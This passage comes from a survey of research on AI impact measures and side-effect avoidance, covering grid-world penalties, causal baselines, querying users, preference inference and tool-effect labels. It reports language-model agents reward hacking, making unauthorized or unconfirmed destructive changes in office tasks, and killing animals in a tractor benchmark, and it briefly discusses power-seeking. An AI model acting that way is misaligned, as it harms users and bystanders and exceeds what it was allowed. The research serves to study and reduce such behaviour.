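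The method allows both good and bad offsetting because the reference agent follows the baseline policy from the start of the episode. An appendix to the paper relies on a state-based task reward to prevent bad offsetting, but none of the reported experiments tests this remedy. The Soko-coin worlds could not test it because the agent cannot put a coin back.

### Later work

The future-task reward protects only the agent's own ability to do future tasks. *Be Considerate* by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) extends this protection to other agents. In one of its grid worlds, two agents each need the same key to finish a job. When the first agent gave the second agent's reward almost no weight, it left with the key, and the first agent scored −24 and the second −123. With a weight between about 0.011 and 1, it spent one extra step returning the key, and the scores were −25 and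 −33. With a weight above 1, it waited while the second agent used the key first, and the scores were −33 and −25. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also contrasts protecting the agent's own options with protecting other people from harm.

Large environments pose a harder problem. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that the work of estimating how easily an agent can get from every state to every other grows with the square of the number of states. They used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which living cell patterns spread and die. They measured attainable utility instead of reachability, with a single auxiliary reward that a neural network produced from random exploration.

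In the most chaotic of four SafeLife tasks, their agent caused 39% of the side effects of an ordinary agent and earned 111% of its reward. In another task, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. When they set the penalty weight high enough, the agent stopped moving. These results are encouraging for penalties based on options, but they don't show that the future-task reward would work at that scale.

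In 2021, Krakovna said that SafeLife was the most complex environment in which anyone had tested an impact measure, and that she wanted to see tests in something more like a real room. Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds. One reason is that using them requires observing the state of the environment, and an agent working in the open world sees only part of it.

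Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models in the box world with no auxiliary reward, and told them only what the grid looked like and which moves they could make. Each model's hidden safety score was 6 to 10 points lower than its visible reward, out of a maximum of about 45.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects without using reachability. It gives language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes the user has authorized, and any other change, apart from routine bookkeeping, counts as damage. An email the user asked for is therefore exempt, even though nobody can unsend it. Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Many of these came from ambiguous requests, where the model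 should have asked a question before acting. When the request was unambiguous, 4.1% of successful runs included unauthorized changes.

Such a list separates required effects from avoidable ones more clearly than the future-task reward does, but designers have to write one for every task, which Krakovna and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

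## Telling intended effects from incidental ones

With a general criterion for intended effects, designers would not have to list the authorized changes for each task. Researchers have proposed several such criteria, but most fail when an unwanted effect follows from the task in the same way as a wanted one.

### Exempting whatever follows from the task

The simplest rule exempts every change that the completed task goes on to cause. If the task were to cure cancer, the penalty would not count the patients' longer lives.

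Suppose the task is to paint all cars pink, and the AI uses paint made of tiny self-replicating machines. The machines turn the cars pink, as the task requires, but then keep replicating and consume whatever is nearby. This destruction results from the paint job, just as the owners noticing the new colour does, so the rule exempts both. People would accept the owners noticing but not the destruction, but a rule based on that difference would have to specify what people value. Impact penalties were appealing because "low impact" seemed easier to define than "low harm".

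One possible repair is to exempt only the consequences that follow from most ways of doing the task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice, and very few lead to replicating machines. This condition is looser than exempting only the effects the task requires. But it is unclear how to count ways of doing a task, and a typical consequence can still be bad. For example, an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try hard to release no radioactivity. If most ways of shutting the plant down release some, the rule exempts a typical release and the AI has no reason to release less.

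If no neutral rule works, a designer could exempt a short list of good consequences and penalize the rest. The impact measure could also rank a plan's effects by size, so operators can review the largest ones first. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent needs feedback from the designer.

### Conditioning on a permitted result

Armstrong and Levinstein exempt one chosen result. Their ordinary penalty compares the probabilities of future worlds given that the AI was switched on (X) and given that it was not (¬X). The modified penalty compares only worlds that contain the same message, O:

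R = max over worlds w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

V_w is a very long list of measurements of world w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The message O appears on both sides of the comparison, with the AI on and with it off, so the AI is not penalized for sending it. The comparison makes sense only if the message could also appear without the AI, so a backup system sends a random message when the AI is off.

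This leaves the message as the only means of influence, but the message can still be dangerous. If it persuaded its reader to build a weapon, it would do so no matter who had sent it, so there would be no difference to penalize.

A second version conditions on an announcement of success. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random draw picks one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. Without the AI, this happens one time in a thousand. An ordinary penalty would count any large increase in that probability as impact. The conditioned penalty doesn't, because it compares only worlds in which the owners picked the winner. It still penalizes any difference between getting rich on the AI's tip and getting rich on a lucky draw, so it exempts less than the first version does.

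Armstrong and Levinstein chose the announcement because it is easier to define than being rich. They warn against making it the AI's goal, since the AI could bring about the announcement without making anyone money. They use it only to pick out successes among the worlds in which the AI was off, where it is a reasonable sign of success.

They also don't want success without the AI to be too unlikely, which rules out many of the tasks people would most want help with. A random message would almost never contain a cancer cure. If people announced a cure anyway, the likeliest explanation would be a mistake or fraud, so the penalty would be lower for worlds that resemble one where the cure isn't real.

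Another of their proposals divides a large effect between two AIs. One calculates the horizontal coordinate for a laser that can deflect an asteroid, and the other calculates the vertical one. Each must have low impact only on the assumption that the other is off, in which case the laser would miss anyway. With both on, the laser deflects the asteroid. This method fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other working, because each would have to act on an assumption it could see was false.

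### Following the causal graph

Lindner and colleagues want a baseline that lets the agent close the door behind it but not put the rescued vase back on the belt. They suggest using a causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. The consequences of the task are the children of the goal state, meaning the nodes its arrows lead to. The baseline would stop the agent from interfering with those nodes and allow offsetting everywhere else. The agent could not put the vase back, because the vase is intact as a result of being off the belt. It could still close the door, because the open door is a cause of reaching the store, not an effect of it.

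In a harder example from Daniel Filan, an agent sets up a nuclear power plant that causes some pollution, which the agent should clean up. Krakovna told AXRP that the pollution is not an intended effect, while the longer lives after a cancer cure are. But if the goal state is a running plant, the pollution and the electricity supply are both its children, so the rule discourages the agent from cleaning up the pollution. A designer could avoid this by making "homes have electricity" the goal state, since the pollution is not a child of that state, but the designer would have to know in advance that the pollution was unwanted. Krakovna thought that separating such effects might require information about human preferences.

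The rule also protects nothing when a task has no goal state, as with the chemical plant in Lindner and colleagues' earlier example, which earns reward for as long as it produces. They leave this case open and suggest starting from causal influence diagrams, which add an agent's decisions and rewards to a causal graph.

### Asking the user

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that asks the user which effects are acceptable. The agent represents the world by features, such as whether a carpet is clean. It may change some features (free features) and must not change others (locked features), and it treats the rest as locked until the user says otherwise.

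In their example, the agent has to turn off a switch quickly. The fastest route dirties a carpet. The alternatives all go through a closed door, and some also require moving a box that may hold something fragile. The agent works out its best route for each possible set of answers and drops any feature that none of these routes would change. It then asks one question about at most *k* features. It chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by not having asked a better question.

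Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. Its advantage over a greedy method was largest when all ten carpets mattered and the agent could ask about four. The trials tested how well the agent chose its question, but not whether real users would understand it or answer correctly.

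An extension handles the open door by allowing features to be revertible, which means that the agent may change them as long as it restores them by the end. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so the agent did better by asking about the carpet than by asking whether it could leave the door open.

Sometimes every way of doing the task changes something the agent has no permission to change. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case. The agent aims to ask about as few effects as possible and either find a safe plan or prove that none exists. It asks permission for a required effect, whereas an impact measure would penalize it. The method still depends on the list of features. If nothing on the list represents replicating machines, the agent won't ask about them.

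### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tried to get the same information without asking, by inferring it from the places people live in, which they have already arranged to suit themselves. If someone has been walking around a room and the vase in it is still intact, that person probably cares about the vase.

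Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that a person called Alice acted for some time before the robot arrived. The robot sees only the resulting state, s₀. For each possible set of preferences θ, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

It assumes that Alice usually, but not always, chose the better action, and looks for the θ that best explains s₀. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of this inferred reward and the reward the designer specified.

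Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives in small grid worlds. Relative reachability used an inaction baseline.

| Situation | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no reward specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
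| Train needs battery, reward mentions train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs battery, reward omits train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The battery worlds test an effect that is wanted but irreversible. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and nobody replaces used ones. Alice began with two batteries, one is left, and the train is still running. From this, RLSP infers that she wants the train to run, so the robot uses the last battery. Both penalties count the used battery as damage.

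The inference was partly wrong, because RLSP also concluded that Alice disliked batteries. The evidence barely distinguished a dislike of batteries from a wish to keep the train going. This did no harm here, but a robot that could get rid of batteries in other ways might have done so.

RLSP failed on the last vase because Alice had never had a reason to go near it, so the intact vase gave the robot no evidence of her preferences. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it considered histories in which she could have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase. The replicating paint raises the same problem, but uncertainty about the starting point doesn't solve it. Nobody has ever been able to make such paint, so its absence is no evidence that people don't want it. Shah and colleagues give the related example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there,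 so RLSP would not infer the preference.

They also note that the inferred reward tends to favour keeping things as they are, while the task usually requires a change. Adding the inferred reward to the task reward therefore brings back the problem of choosing a weight.

RLSP needed hand-written features and a known model of the world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned models in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), and reproduced skills in a physics simulator from a single observed state. But copying a skill is a different problem from avoiding side effects, and Krakovna and colleagues thought it unclear how well an agent could learn from human oversight to avoid them.

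### Declaring what tools do

Language-model agents often act through software tools, and a tool's designer can state in advance what it changes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office called EffectWorld on this idea. Each tool carries one of four labels:

- **Pure:** it only computes something from its input.
- **Read:** it looks at data without changing anything.
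- **Write:** it makes a change that someone can correct later.
- **Destructive:** it does something irreversible, such as deleting data, sending an email or paying.

Before making a destructive call, the agent must propose it and wait for the user's confirmation. It must also read data before changing it, and must not repeat an action if doing so would create a duplicate.

A replay test reruns the agent's calls without one of them and marks that call as unnecessary if the final state is the same and no new errors appear. The test finds wasted effort but doesn't identify incidental effects, because it removes only pure and read calls, never writes. An email to the wrong person, for example, changes the final state, so the test would count it as necessary.

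A separate check catches unrequested changes. A task fails if anything outside its goal has changed, and the program that generates the task supplies the goal. Both checks work only if the tester can restart the world and has a record of everything that matters in it. The second check also needs a list of intended effects, though a program writes it.

Before fine-tuning on examples of correct behaviour, the small model Qwen3-4B changed unrelated items in 10% of 498 office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. Afterwards, it solved more than 99% of the tasks with no violations.

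The training transferred only partly to an online shop with tools the model had never seen. With a cleaner set of training data, the success rate there rose from 74% to 83%, but unconfirmed destructive calls rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. The model seems to have learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general. Kovalenko and Redchych tried writing each tool's effects into its description and varying the tool names in training. The number of unconfirmed destructive calls then fell from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

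Confirmation is also weaker evidence of what a user wants than it appears. The simulated user approved every proposal it recognized, even one to act on the wrong item.

Similar problems appear in other recent tests. Kovalenko and Redchych report that agents with full scaffolding still took unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs on ClawsBench, a 2026 test with simulated mail, calendar and document services. They also cite a 2026 study in which leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

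*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would accept a loss to avoid an effect the goal does not mention. Nine language models drove tractors to collect corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it with no penalty or go around it, which usually used a little fuel. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

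Five of six reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) killed fewer than 6% of the animals when the briefing included morality among the things scored, but all six killed more than 84% when it did not. Even with morality included, adding four bullet points about how the tractor worked raised one model's rate from 4% to 39%, while filler text of the same length made no difference. The harvest did not require killing animals, and each model saw the animal and the price before choosing. The difficulty here was getting the model to give the effect any weight, which a better way of classifying effects would not have fixed.

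### Can a criterion do without human values?

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the RLSP paper, argues that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophe, and a useful one still lets the AI do worthwhile things. He thinks researchers have aimed at the first two and said little about the third. Penalizing required effects is a large part of this conflict, because a penalty that doesn't depend on human values also counts the changes that make a task worth doing.

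On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Filan asked Krakovna about a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather a year later, and about someone who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. Both change a great deal, and the obvious difference is that people care about the hurricane. Krakovna pretty much agreed, but she did not think an impact measure had to be free of values. A designer could put preferences into the way the measure describes the world, or into the weights on different options. She thought that keeping the impact penalty separate might still make the whole reward easier to interpret, but she was not certain that this would be easier than learning human values in general. Lindner and colleagues point out that choosing such weights brings back the risk of specifying the wrong reward, which the penalty was supposed to reduce.

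In the comments on her 2020 post, written as Vika, Krakovna suggested that agents might learn much of this without explicit human input, for example by observing how people have arranged the world. Koen Holtman replied that a measure built this way still contains a lot of information about human values, because the real world already reflects them. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement partly about words. Krakovna wanted only to spare designers from writing the values down, and a measure can do that while still depending on them.

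Alexander Turner instead separates two aims he has for impact measures: stopping an advanced AI from seizing power, and preventing ordinary side effects such as broken vases. He thinks a clean solution to the first, if one exists, won't require knowing what particular objects are. Fully achieving the second would, because people value cats and pigeons differently. A measure based on the agent's own options would also miss a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because breaking it barely changes what the agent can achieve.

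Holtman doubted that even the first aim could be achieved without such knowledge. In his view, power-seeking becomes catastrophic when at least two parties with different goals compete, so a theory of it has to represent more than one party. Turner answered that it should be enough for the AI not to gain much power itself.

Turner's narrower aim would make it less important to distinguish wanted side effects from unwanted ones, but it would still penalize effects the task requires. An AI that builds and runs a power plant gains the ability to cut off a city's electricity, and a penalty on gaining power would apply no matter how carefully the AI did the job.
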